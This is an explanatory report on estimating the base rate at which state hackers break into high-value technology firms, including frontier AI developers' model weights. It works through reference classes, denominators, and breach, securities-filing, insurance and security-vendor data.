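# How Often State Hackers Break Into High-Value Technology Firms: Estimating the Base Rate

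## What counts as a successful intrusion, and out of how many

State hacking of companies is espionage in which a state actor (a government agency, or a contractor or group working for one) enters a firm's computer network without permission, usually to copy something valuable. Firms that hold something a state might want need to know how often these operations succeed before they can decide how much protection to buy. These firms include frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. In numbers, the question is how many out of 20 comparable technology firms lose a prized asset to a state over five years.

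The unit for counting exposure is the firm-year, one firm observed for one year. Twenty firms over five years give 100 firm-years if all twenty exist throughout. If four of them open only at the start of the fourth year, the total is 88. If states stole the prized asset three times in the full 100 firm-years, the base rate would be 3% a year. A base rate is how often an event happens in a defined group over a defined time, before considering what is special about any one member.

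The group is called the reference class, and the rate depends heavily on which firms are in it. If the class grows from 20 firms to 2,000, most of them with little that a foreign government would want, and the count rises to ten thefts in the same five years, the rate drops to 10 in 10,000 firm-years, or 0.1%. Both figures are correct for their own class, so a firm that uses one has to argue that it resembles the firms in that class. The analyst also has to choose the firms by features that were visible beforehand, such as size or the kind of asset they hold. A class made up of firms whose losses made the news will have a rate near 100%, whatever the true risk.

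A campaign is one planned operation by one actor, and it may hit many firms. If a single campaign produced all three thefts, the rate is still 3% a year, but it is a less reliable estimate because the number of thefts depended on one government's decision and could easily have been zero or six.

### Three levels of success

"Broke in" can mean at least three things: the attacker gained a foothold in the network, such as control of an employee's laptop; reached the system that holds the asset; or copied the asset out. Each step is harder than the one before, so fewer intrusions get that far. Suppose 100 firm-years contain 30 footholds, of which 8 lead to the asset and 3 end with the attacker copying it. The yearly rate is then 30%, 8% or 3%, depending on which step the analyst counts.

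The tenfold gap between the first and the last figure is larger than many disagreements about this risk, and two analysts could produce it from identical records by counting different levels of intrusion. Mixing levels within one count is worse. If the records for ten of the firms list every foothold (15, say) and those for the other ten list only thefts (one), adding them gives 16 events and a rate of 16%, which is neither the rate of footholds nor the rate of thefts.

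Analysts can convert between levels. In the example, one foothold in ten ended in theft, so an analyst who knew only the number of footholds could multiply it by 0.1 to estimate the number of thefts. But that fraction has to come from cases in which investigators followed the intrusion to its end, and there is no reason to expect it to be the same for a firm that keeps its asset on the office network as for one that keeps it on isolated machines.

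Published definitions do not match these levels. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, a yearly compilation of cases from almost a hundred contributing organisations, separates incidents from breaches. An incident is any event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset. A breach is an incident with confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party. The report covers more than 31,000 incidents, of which more than 22,000 were breaches. An incident can be less than a foothold, since the definition includes a flood of traffic that knocks a website offline without anyone getting in. Stealing a customer list counts as a breach just as stealing the firm's most valuable secret does, so a breach can also fall far short of "asset taken".

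In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND asked experts how feasible each of 38 attack methods would be. It counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker steal the weights, even without giving full access. This definition is stricter than counting any foothold, since running code on a random company device with no useful permissions did not qualify, but looser than requiring the attacker to reach the asset.

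### Why the denominator is the harder half

The base rate is the number of successful intrusions (the numerator) divided by the number of firm-years in which one could have happened (the denominator). The denominator is harder to document, because a theft may lead to a lawsuit or a news story, while a year without one leaves no record. Estimating it requires a list of every firm that held a relevant asset in each year, including private firms that say little about what they own. It also requires judging which of those firms would have noticed a theft, since a firm that wasn't looking could have been robbed without knowing it. Intrusions that appear in no record, known as the dark figure, are missing from the numerator even though the firms that suffered them are still counted in the denominator.

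Much of the published material gives counts without a denominator. *Mind the denominator* (Jardine, 2018) points out that crime statistics routinely relate offences to population, whereas many cybersecurity metrics are raw counts, such as the number of phishing websites. *The Denominator* (Geer, 2015) discusses an earlier version of Jardine's argument and agrees that counts of events per unit of time must mislead, because they leave out how much opportunity for trouble there was. The correction can be large. Geer reports that Jardine concluded cyberspace is far safer than people commonly think. Governments have the same difficulty. An Aspen Digital paper on national cyber metrics considers the percentage of malicious activity that defenders prevent and calls it a great metric in principle, but identifies the denominator as the problem.

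Percentages can also mislead if they have the wrong denominator. Ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, was present in 48% of the breaches in the 2026 Verizon data. In an appendix to the Verizon report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns against reading this as a 48% chance of being hit. The denominator includes only breaches that somebody detected, that met the criteria for inclusion and that reached a contributor. It excludes failed attacks and firms that had no incident. The data are therefore good evidence of what breaches look like when they occur but, as Martin-Vegue says, they provide no evidence of a given organisation's overall probability of having one.

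Attempts, alerts and victims are different units, and sources switch between them with little warning. In a hypothetical campaign, a state actor sends 500 deceptive emails to staff at ten firms, and security software raises 60 alerts. The attacker gains a foothold in two of the firms and takes the asset from one. The success rate is 1 in 500 per email, 1 in 60 per alert, 1 in 10 per targeted firm and 1 in 2 per firm entered. If the reference class has 20 firms and all this happened within a year, the rate is also 1 in 20 firm-years. Only the last is a base rate as this report uses the term. The number of alerts depends more on how the software is configured than on the attacker, since one intrusion can set off hundreds or none.

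### Model weights as the asset

A frontier AI developer's most valuable asset is usually its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Training adjusts these numbers, using large amounts of data and computing power, until the model performs well, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

A state might want a model's weights mainly because stealing them avoids the cost of developing the model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Those models are old by now, but the asymmetry matters more than the exact figures. A thief pays for electricity and chips but avoids the developer's spending on computing, data and research. A thief can also run the model without the restrictions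 and monitoring that the developer applies to customers. The only other thing the thief needs is the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, and RAND thought an attacker might infer that from the weights.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), compares model weights with the know-how behind them. Stolen weights give a thief immediate capability without further research, while stolen know-how can improve every later model if the thief has the chips and engineers to use it. In that respect, know-how may be worth more than any single model.

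Thefts of model weights and leaks of research secrets need to be counted separately. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario of how AI might develop, uses estimates of about two terabytes for a set of weights and one kilobyte for a damaging leak of research secrets. Copying terabytes out of a data centre is a distinct act that a defender might see or block, so reaching the weights and taking them are separate events. A kilobyte of secrets can leave in someone's memory after a conversation. A base rate for the theft of weights can therefore at least be defined, but it does not measure how often developers lose secrets of every kind.

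### Grades of attacker and of defence

"State actor" covers a wide range of effort. In a 2024 study, RAND sorted attacks into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matched them with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is meant to stop attacks of the same-numbered grade. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint both scales unchanged.

| Grade | Team and time | Budget for the operation | What the attacker starts with | Matching security level |
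|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1: can likely thwart OC1 |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2: can likely thwart most OC2 efforts |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider | Up to $1 million (far less for an insider) | Major infrastructure; or an insider's access | SL3: can likely thwart OC3 |
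| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | SL4: can likely thwart most OC4 operations |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built over decades | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most OC5 operations |

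The grades describe operations, so one intelligence service can run an OC3 operation against one firm and an OC5 operation against another. The budgets cover only the specific operation, not the tools and access a state already has. RAND notes that for such actors the marginal cost of one more attack is much lower than the full cost of developing it. An OC4 team also includes specialists in human intelligence and physical operations. A state can steal an asset by bribing an employee, which a record of network intrusions will miss, so a firm's total risk of losing the asset is higher than its risk of losing it to hackers.

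RAND adds that the top cyber-capable nations can execute OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. This is the closest figure to a frequency in the scheme, but it measures capacity. It doesn't show how many operations target technology firms rather than ministries or armies, or how many succeed. Dean's table restates it as over 100 operations executed per year worldwide, which is a count of actual operations rather than a capacity.

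RAND's security levels are less precise than their numbering suggests. The phrase "can likely thwart" has no probability attached, and for SL5 it weakens to a plausible claim. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community. The experts behind the study agreed closely on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. This disagreement matters for estimation because the higher levels are meant to stop states, and at those levels an analyst cannot simply infer a theft rate from a firm's security level.

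### From a yearly rate to a probability over several years

A yearly rate is not yet the chance of a loss over a planning period. Call the rate r and the number of years t, and suppose for now that r stays constant and that one theft neither raises nor lowers the chance of another. Cut the period into n short slices. The chance of getting through one slice without a theft is about 1 − rt/n, and the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − rt/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the slices get shorter this product approaches exp(−rt), so

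P(at least one theft in t years) = 1 − exp(−rt).

With r = 0.03 and t = 5, the result is 1 − exp(−0.15), or 13.9%. Multiplying 3% by five gives 15%, which is close enough for most purposes, but this shortcut fails when the rate is high. For footholds, at 30% a year, it gives an impossible 150%, while the formula gives 78%. To answer the opening question, about 2.8 of 20 firms with a yearly theft rate of 3% should lose the asset at least once in five years. This is slightly fewer than the three thefts expected, because a state may steal from the same firm twice. If the rate changes from year to year, the sum of the yearly rates replaces rt.

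Some sources instead give a probability per attempt, which needs a different conversion. In a press release for its study, RAND (2024) said that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing vulnerability in a model's machine-learning software, and that the most capable state might have more than an 80% chance. Those figures cover one step of a theft, in a single operation against an average technology company with only basic protection. In its note on the scores, RAND adds that the chance of at least one success is higher with many attempts.

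Dean's testable definition of the security levels can be used to calculate how much repeated attempts raise the risk. A developer has reached a given level for its weights if it has a 95% probability of withstanding an attempt by the matching attacker to steal them in under two months. One such attempt in a year means a 5% chance of loss. Six successive attempts, if independent, mean a chance of 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Assuming independence probably understates the risk, since attackers learn from failure. The same firm with the same defences can therefore face a yearly risk of 5% or 26%, depending on its targeting intensity, meaning how many serious campaigns states aim at it in a year and with what resources.

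## Breach databases, company disclosures and insurance claims

No public body keeps a full list of the firms that state hackers have broken into. Any count has to start with records kept for other purposes, such as warning customers, informing shareholders, pricing insurance or studying conflict between states. A record's purpose largely determines which intrusions it includes, and most of these purposes have little to do with espionage.

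### What lets a case into a database

The VERIS Community Database, or VCDB, has the most open entry rules. Anyone may propose a case if the information is already public, and volunteers then code it using VERIS, a shared vocabulary for describing who caused an incident, what they did, which systems they affected and what harm followed. Verizon started the database because agreements with its partners and customers stop it from releasing the raw data behind its yearly breach report. The first batch of more than 1,200 incidents came from the US health department, state attorneys general, press releases and media reports.

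The numbering of proposals on the VCDB list had passed 20,670 by May 2024, though a proposal is not yet a coded incident. On one day that month, new proposals included a lawsuit over lost employee data, a ransomware attack on a law firm and a supplier's breach that affected a health service. Events like these give someone, such as a plaintiff or an extortionist, a reason to make them public, while the quiet copying of a chip design usually doesn't.

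Verizon's own report also includes private cases. Its contributors include police forces, forensic firms, law firms and cyber insurers. To enter the 2026 edition, an incident had to fall between November 2024 and October 2025 and involve a confirmed loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The contributor also had to know at least one thing the attacker did and, in most cases, supply at least seven coded details. Verizon relaxes the seven-detail rule for confirmed breaches, which helps include espionage cases with little documentation, but breaches that nobody detected are still missing from the data.

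State-affiliated actors appear in 14% or 15% of the breaches, depending on the passage of Verizon's report, and espionage was a motive in 13%. Verizon calculates these percentages only from breaches where the relevant detail is known. It had identified the type of outside attacker in 16,491 breaches, so state-affiliated actors were involved in about 2,300 to 2,500 breaches in a year. A few campaigns could account for many of these. In July 2025, for example, Chinese state actors used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to enter hundreds of networks. If Verizon's contributors recorded 300 of those intrusions as breaches, that campaign would make up about an eighth of the state-affiliated total.

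For each sector, the table multiplies Verizon's breach count by its espionage share. The results are only rough, because they assume Verizon knew the motive in every case.

| Sector | Breaches | Espionage share | Implied espionage breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public administration | 2,410 | 33% | about 800 |
| Utilities | 597 | 71% | about 420 |
| Manufacturing | 2,713 | 15% | about 410 |
| Information | 1,099 | 16% | about 180 |
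| Professional services | 2,558 | 5% | about 130 |
| Finance | 1,300 | 3% | about 40 |

Espionage makes up nearly five times as large a share of cases in utilities as in manufacturing, but the two sectors have about the same number of espionage cases. The share is low in manufacturing because criminals also attack manufacturers in large numbers. A wave of ransomware would lower it further even if the number of espionage cases stayed the same. An AI developer is also hard to assign to a sector, because software publishers belong to the information sector and research companies to professional services, where the espionage share is a third of the information sector's.

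Company size would help narrow the comparison, but contributors often leave it out. Of the 1,099 information-sector breaches, 59 hit organisations with more than 1,000 employees, 202 hit smaller ones and 838 hit organisations of unknown size. The number of breaches at large firms in the sector could therefore be anywhere from 59 to 897. Even with an exact count of large information companies, their breach rate would be uncertain by a factor of 15, without yet considering who the attackers were.

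The espionage share varies even more by location. Espionage was a motive in 3% of North American breaches, 27% of those in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 36% of those in Asia and the Pacific. States may well spy more in Asia, but they are unlikely to have so little interest in American firms. Verizon attributes part of the Asian figure to which organisations supply its data there. It also warns that ransomware may be over-represented because samples of it are so plentiful. That would lower the espionage share wherever ransomware dominates the data, as it may in North America. An American AI developer that relied on the figure for its own region would probably be using too low an espionage share.

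The shares also jump from year to year. In manufacturing, the espionage share rose from 3% to 20% in the 2025 edition, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, and then fell to 15% in 2026. The rise could reflect a real surge in spying or a change in who contributed cases. Verizon's stated margin of error for breaches, at most 0.9 percentage points either way, covers only random sampling error, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. Verizon acknowledges that classified breaches are less likely to reach it than publicly disclosed ones.

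Researchers of international conflict have built databases that select incidents for their political nature. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, tracks publicly known state-sponsored operations from 2005 onward. The Dyadic Cyber Incident and Dispute data covers operations between pairs of rival states. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents, run by a group of research institutes, more broadly covers publicly reported incidents with a political dimension, including attacks on critical infrastructure. In the first two, the share attributed to states is close to 100% by design, so it cannot be used to estimate how common state attacks are. An entry often describes a whole campaign rather than a single victim. These databases are useful for finding cases and identifying active states, but they cannot supply a denominator because they do not list the companies that states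 did not attack.

### Breach laws protect personal data

Much of the public record of breaches exists because laws require firms to report them. All 50 American states, the District of Columbia and three territories have breach notification laws. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (Avanzi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) describes how these laws differ. They apply when there is unauthorised access to personal information, though states define this differently and many set a minimum number of affected residents. In 2021, 17 of the 54 jurisdictions did not require firms to notify the attorney general. Fourteen required it for any reportable breach, and most of the rest set a threshold of 250, 500 or 1,000 affected residents.

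State hackers can copy a processor design, a program's source code or a set of model weights without touching any resident's personal information. These breach-notification laws then don't require the firm to tell anyone. If the hackers also copy the staff directory, the firm may have to send a notice, but it will be about the directory, so the public record of a serious theft could be just a letter to employees about their personal data.

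These sources also miss other kinds of state intrusion. North Korea has placed large numbers of IT workers in foreign companies under stolen identities. Companies don't have to disclose that they hired one, so Verizon estimated the number of workers from the number of identities. About 15,000 possible stolen identities, at three to five per worker, suggest a few thousand workers. The estimate is rough, but it doesn't depend on reports from victims.

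Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, an American non-profit, runs one of the best-known collections of breach reports. The archived version that researchers commonly use covers 2005 to 2018 and sorts breaches by method, such as hacking or a lost laptop. It has no category for state attackers, so it cannot show their share of breaches. According to Avanzi and colleagues, outsiders do not know the exact collection standards of this database or of two commercial ones, from Advisen and SAS. New reporting laws, growing media interest and additional sources can raise the counts even if the risk stays the same. This may be why published studies of breach trends contradict one another.

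Avanzi and colleagues used only the notices that firms send to attorneys general, in the eight states that publish enough detail to calculate reporting delays. These notices follow fixed rules, and each affected business counts as a separate event, which suits a calculation in firm-years. The study also corrects for reporting delays. Suppose firms have reported 60 breaches from the past year and, judging by earlier years, 75% of breaches are reported by this point. The expected final number is 60 / 0.75, or 80. After this kind of correction, the study found that breach frequency was fairly stable before 2020 and rose afterwards, while reporting delays lengthened. The method works well for delayed notices, but it cannot account for stolen designs that never required a notice, because such cases are missing from the earlier years too.

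The Cyentia Institute, an American research firm, has used the Advisen data to estimate the yearly probability that a company of a given size suffers a significant incident. These estimates have the denominator that a base rate needs, but they combine every kind of attacker and are based only on incidents that became known. A large firm's figure is therefore neither its chance of losing an asset to a state nor a safe upper limit on that chance, since it omits thefts that stayed secret.

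### Filings to shareholders

Securities law can require companies to disclose thefts that breach laws don't cover. Since December 2023, most companies listed in the United States have had to report material cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for important news between regular reports. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and the company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material.

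This test does not depend on personal data. In 2025 a state actor took source code and details of undisclosed vulnerabilities from F5, an American maker of networking products. Verizon's review of the year also includes the case. A theft like that could matter a great deal to investors even if it exposed no personal data. Filings are therefore the most promising of these records for finding thefts of valuable technology.

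Company disclosures still have serious gaps as data for a base rate. The company itself judges materiality, and a stolen design may take years to affect sales, in ways that no one may ever be able to trace. A larger company can also plausibly call a larger theft immaterial. Private companies that have no reporting duties to American investors file nothing, however valuable their technology.

The rule also doesn't require a company to identify the attacker, only to describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact. A count of filings that name a state actor would therefore include only incidents where the company worked out who was responsible and chose to say so. It would be a minimum for state intrusions among material incidents, and probably a low one.

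Disclosures of state hacking may also arrive late, because the US Attorney General can delay a filing if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and extensions can bring the total to 120 days, or longer with a special order. Such delays are more likely for espionage than for ordinary crime, so a count of the latest few months could miss espionage cases even if it includes ransomware attacks from the same period.

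Companies have changed how they use Item 1.05. In May 2024, an official at the Securities and Exchange Commission asked them to report incidents they had not found material under Item 8.01, a general heading for other events. An analyst who searches only Item 1.05 will miss intrusions that companies disclosed voluntarily under Item 8.01. Comparing the first months of the rule with later years is also unsafe, because part of any fall in Item 1.05 reports would come from companies switching headings.

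In *Nation state threats*, an issue of the newsletter *Material Incidents*, Matt searched about 4,500 annual reports with a cybersecurity section and found that 41 (just under 1%) mentioned a risk from nation states. Ten of these came from technology companies and nine from industrial ones. The mentions describe perceived danger, so the percentage is not a rate of intrusion. The low figure mostly suggests that lawyers at the other companies saw no need to mention nation states.

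### What insurers pay for

Unlike the other record-keepers, insurers have a list of every firm that could have had an event. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) defines frequency as the number of claims per policy. If an insurer has 10,000 one-year policies in force and receives 300 claims, the frequency is 3% a year. The denominator includes the firms that had nothing to report. This is probably the best kind of evidence on how often ransomware attacks happen.

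When insurance claims are used to estimate the rate of espionage, the problem is the numerator, the count of break-ins. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026), made with the industry data group CyberAcuView, reviewed about 70,000 American claims from January 2019 to October 2025, roughly 38,000 of which led to a recorded payment. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon Business study finds median breach costs have nearly doubled since 2019*, the median cost was $61,000 in 2019 and $110,000 in 2024. These are plausible sums for forensic work, legal advice and a few days of lost business, but they have no clear relation to the value of a copied design that took hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

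Policies generally cover measurable costs, such as restoring systems, replacing lost income, paying a ransom or defending a lawsuit. Most do not cover the fall in value of a trade secret once a competitor has it, partly because the amount is hard to agree on. In claims data reported by Insurance Journal (2026), business interruption and ransom payments were the two largest costs of ransomware events. In another Insurance Journal article (2026), Chubb linked rising claim costs at large companies to business interruption and to lawsuits over breaches and privacy. A spy who wants to stay in the network avoids disrupting the business, demands no ransom and gives customers no reason to sue. The victim may be able to claim only the cost of an investigation, and a large firm may pay that itself if it is below the deductible.

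The categories in claims studies reflect what insurers pay for. NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study* sorts 10,402 claims by causes such as ransomware, wire transfer fraud, staff mistake and "hacker", but none of the named causes is a state actor. Its data types include personal, health and payment information. A stolen design could fall under "critical files" or "other non-public data", but no category is specific to intellectual property. A reader therefore could not identify an espionage claim even if the data included one.

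Exclusions for state-backed attacks remove a different set of events from the claims data. Since the end of March 2023, Lloyd's of London, the largest specialist insurance market, has required new and renewed standalone cyber policies to exclude at least those state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or its security capabilities. Insurers worried that another attack like NotPetya, the destructive Russian malware that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017, could produce thousands of claims at once.

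Copying one company's source code would rarely disable a country, so the minimum exclusion would not normally apply to it. Some insurers write broader exclusions, but espionage is rare in claims data mainly because it causes little insured loss. The exclusions may still affect how people label a case. A policyholder that could lose its cover if a government is named has a reason to leave the attacker unidentified, while the insurer may have a reason to look harder. An attribution in a claims file is therefore less neutral than one in a forensic report.

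### The level of success these records measure

These records come closest to measuring a point between the first and third of the three levels of success. In Verizon's data, a breach means that some data got out, which is more than a foothold, but the attacker did not necessarily get the prized asset.

The data poorly cover cases where an intruder gained a foothold but was not confirmed to have taken anything. The information sector had 1,703 incidents, of which 1,099 were breaches, leaving 604 without confirmed disclosure of data. Those 604 can include traffic floods as well as footholds. State actors who spent months in a network without leaving proof that they copied data would also be in this group, if they were recorded at all.

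VERIS records the kinds of system and data affected, but it has no entry for "asset reached". An analyst might therefore learn that an intruder was on a server but not whether that server held model weights.

The best clue to "asset taken" is the data type that VERIS calls secrets, which appears in 13% of all breaches in Verizon's 2026 report. Secrets are not among the four most common data types in the information sector, and the fourth appears in 24% of breaches there, so the share for secrets can be no higher than that. IBM's 2026 cost study, as summarised in ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*, gives a much higher figure for intellectual property, 32% of breaches. The two studies use different samples and categories, and neither figure separates out thefts of a firm's most prized asset or thefts by states. Verizon also says that contributors commonly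 record "internal" data in ransomware cases because it isn't clear what the attackers took.

These records can therefore provide a minimum count of thefts of prized assets by states, built case by case from incidents like the one at F5, but not a yearly rate.

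## Security vendors' telemetry and state-attack warnings

Security companies and large platform operators see many state operations that never lead to a breach notice, a filing or an insurance claim. They do so through telemetry, the data their software sends back from customers' devices and accounts. CrowdStrike, an American security firm, monitors its customers' computers. Microsoft and Google also monitor their own email and cloud services. Each company sees only what its own sensors pick up among its own customers. In *Russian cyberattacks pose greater risk to governments*, Microsoft (2021) acknowledged that it had limited visibility into attacks on servers that organisations run themselves and on customers of other providers. A firm that runs its own servers and buys its security software elsewhere could therefore have its most valuable asset stolen without the theft appearing in Microsoft's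 figures.

### What a warning means

Google has warned Gmail users about government-backed attacks since 2012. It sends these warnings even when it has blocked the attempt, according to *A reminder about government-backed phishing* (Huntley, 2018). Most of the attempts are simple. *Protecting users from government-backed hacking and disinformation* (Huntley, 2019) reports that over 90% of the users Google warned between July and September 2019 had received emails designed to steal their passwords or other login details. Google told users in *Countering threats from Iran* (2021) that a warning means they were targeted, not that their account was compromised.

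Apple's notices concern mercenary spyware, which private companies develop and sell, mostly to governments. Apple describes the notices as high-confidence alerts that an attacker has singled out a user, but it doesn't disclose what triggers them. Only a forensic examination can confirm that spyware got onto the phone, according to Amnesty International's *What are the Apple threat notifications?* Such examinations have confirmed it in many cases.

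Apple began warning users in 99 countries in late October 2026. Germany's federal cybersecurity office advised recipients to treat their phones as possibly compromised, according to Soha's *Tất cả người dùng iPhone chú ý cảnh báo khẩn từ Apple* (2026). This is sensible advice for phone owners, but an analyst who applied it when estimating a base rate would count every attempted attack as a successful one.

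Microsoft's notices cover a wider range of events. The company notifies a customer whenever it observes a state actor targeting or compromising an organisation or an individual account holder (Microsoft, 2021), so its totals combine failed attempts with successful ones.

None of these companies counts how many firms are targeted. If a state actor sends deceptive emails to 30 engineers at one company, Google may send 30 warnings and also alert the company's administrator. The same person can also receive several warnings. *Identifying vulnerabilities and protecting you from phishing* (Gidwani, 2020) reported that attackers targeted one in five of the warned accounts more than once in 2019. *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reported that a journalist who received one of Apple's October notices told his followers it was his third that year.

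### The published counts

| Company | Period | Notices sent |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Two years to mid-2020 | 13,000 |
| Microsoft | July 2020 to June 2021 | about 7,500 |
| Google | 2018 | about 53,000 (calculated from the fall in 2019) |
| Google | 2019 | almost 40,000 |
| Google | January to September 2020 | 33,015 |
| Google | January to mid-October 2021 | over 50,000 |

Microsoft put its total at 20,500 notifications over three years, or about 6,800 a year. That matches the 13,000 that Insurance Journal reported for the first two years plus the 7,500 that Fortune (2021) reported for the third. It is harder to reconcile with a 2019 report by Cyware, a news aggregator, that Microsoft had notified nearly 10,000 customers in about a year. If that was the first of the three years, only about 3,000 notifications remain for the second. Either the number fell by two-thirds in the second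 year and more than doubled in the third, or Cyware's 10,000 and Insurance Journal's 13,000 count different things.

Google's counts depend heavily on individual campaigns and on when it sends its warnings, which it does in batches so that attackers cannot work out how it detected them. It sent 1,755 warnings in April 2020, according to its *Updates about government-backed hacking and disinformation* (2020). *Google warned users of 33,015 nation-state attacks since January* (Paganini, 2020) gives a total of 11,023 for that quarter, so May and June averaged about 4,600 each. The 2021 count was nearly 33% higher than at the same point in 2020, largely because Google had blocked an unusually large campaign by the Russian group APT28, so much of the rise came from failed attacks.

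Infosecurity Magazine (2021) compared Google's 50,000 warnings with Microsoft's roughly 20,000 over three years. The two companies monitor different accounts and apply different rules, so Google's higher count doesn't mean that its users were in more danger.

The 2021 figure appears to be the latest yearly total Google has published, although Google was still sending warnings in 2024, when it described a campaign by the Iranian group APT42. Apple reports how many countries its warnings reach, but not how many users. In August 2026 it warned users in 110 countries, according to 9to5Mac.

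Microsoft's newest report, which covers July 2025 to June 2026, gives its headline sector figures as percentages. Government received 27% of attacks, IT 17%, and research and academia 14%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026). Microsoft put the IT share at 2% in 2021, but that figure covered only state attacks on organisations, whereas the 2026 figures also include attacks by criminals. The apparent eightfold rise may therefore not be real.

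In the 2025 edition, attacks aimed solely at espionage made up 4% of incidents with a known motive, while extortion or ransomware made up at least 52% (Microsoft, *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks*, 2025). Verizon's 13% is not directly comparable because it includes breaches in which espionage was one of several motives.

### How often attempts succeed

Microsoft reported that Russian state actors succeeded in 21% of the attacks it detected in the year to June 2020 and 32% in the following year. Success means a compromise, which could be as little as control of one email account. These rates don't measure the share of firms at risk that were compromised.

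The Associated Press, in *Microsoft* (2021), attributed the higher rate partly to the SolarWinds operation, in which Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in an update to widely used software. One group within that service accounted for more than 92% of the Russian activity Microsoft detected that year, so the 32% mostly reflects one group's results in an exceptional year. According to Microsoft, the tampered update reached roughly 18,000 organisations, but the group followed up in only about 100. Counting every organisation that received the update would give about 180 times as many successes as counting only those the group went on to exploit.

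A success rate also depends on how many low-effort attempts it includes. Suppose a state makes 100 careful attempts and 40 succeed. The next year it repeats them with the same result and adds 900 mass emails, of which 9 succeed. The rate falls from 40% to 4.9%, even though compromises rise from 40 to 49. Microsoft saw this effect in its own data. It attributed a higher rate from July to September 2020 to having seen fewer high-volume campaigns, and said attackers had not necessarily become more successful.

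Microsoft's head of digital security put the success rate for all states together at about 10% to 20%, according to TechHQ's *Microsoft*. In the year to June 2021, 79% of state attacks were against organisations, and 2% of those were against the IT sector. If the 7,500 notifications followed the same pattern, about 120 went to IT organisations, and a 10% to 20% success rate would mean roughly 12 to 24 compromises.

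The yearly rate of compromise cannot be calculated without the number of IT organisations that Microsoft monitored. If there were 1,000, and each compromise hit a different one, the rate would be 1.2% to 2.4%. If there were 50,000, it would be less than 0.05%. The closest figure in Microsoft's public description of its reach is "billions of users, millions of organizations" (Microsoft, 2026).

### CrowdStrike's figures for technology firms

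CrowdStrike publishes figures for the technology sector alone, which makes them more relevant to an AI developer. In its summary of a report covering April 2025 to March 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) attributed more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against the sector to actors linked to China. It also attributed 47% of state-sponsored "hands-on-keyboard" operations to one North Korean group, which it calls FAMOUS CHOLLIMA. In these operations, a person works directly inside the victim's systems rather than relying on malware.

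The two percentages add up to 105%, so they cannot be shares of the same total. Suppose CrowdStrike recorded 100 hands-on-keyboard operations, 47 of them by FAMOUS CHOLLIMA. The percentages would be the same whether Chinese actors carried out 116 of 200 targeted intrusions or 1,160 of 2,000. Without the totals, the percentages don't show whether Chinese actors or FAMOUS CHOLLIMA were more active.

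The 47% also excludes criminals, who carried out 65% of all hands-on-keyboard operations against technology firms. State actors carried out at most the other 35%, so FAMOUS CHOLLIMA carried out at most about 16% of the total.

Neither percentage is a rate per firm. If every state halved its operations, a technology firm's risk would fall by half, but the Chinese share would stay at 58%. The North Korean figure also describes something different from the theft of a prized asset. FAMOUS CHOLLIMA places fraudulent IT workers in technology companies, and CrowdStrike believes the group's main aim is to earn money for the regime. A developer that hires one of these workers gives a state actor a foothold, but the worker may want only the salary.

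The summary's counts of organisations mostly involve criminals. Criminals advertised access to 277 technology companies and named 572 technology organisations on extortion websites. They named only nine defence organisations, but far fewer exist, so the gap doesn't show that defence firms are safer. The Chinese group MURKY PANDA tried lists of likely passwords against more than 340 organisations in several sectors. An analyst could count this as one campaign or as more than 340 targets, but not as more than 340 break-ins.

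### Where vendor figures can mislead

A vendor's customer mix can reverse a comparison between sectors. If states broke into 80 of a vendor's 4,000 technology firms and 20 of its 500 ministries in a year, technology would account for 80% of the intrusions, but the risk would be 2% for a technology firm and 4% for a ministry. CrowdStrike calls technology the most targeted industry while Microsoft puts government first, and both could be right about their own customers.

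A vendor's count of attacks can change because its detection has changed, even if attackers behave as before. If states attack 10,000 organisations in each of two years and the vendor detects half of the attacks in the first year and 60% in the second, its count rises by 20%. Microsoft expects its visibility to grow as more organisations move to the cloud. The number of its Ukrainian customers affected by state activity rose from 6 to more than 1,200 in one year, and Microsoft attributed the increase to the group behind the SolarWinds attack. That explanation is plausible, but checking it would require knowing how many Ukrainian customers Microsoft monitored in each year.

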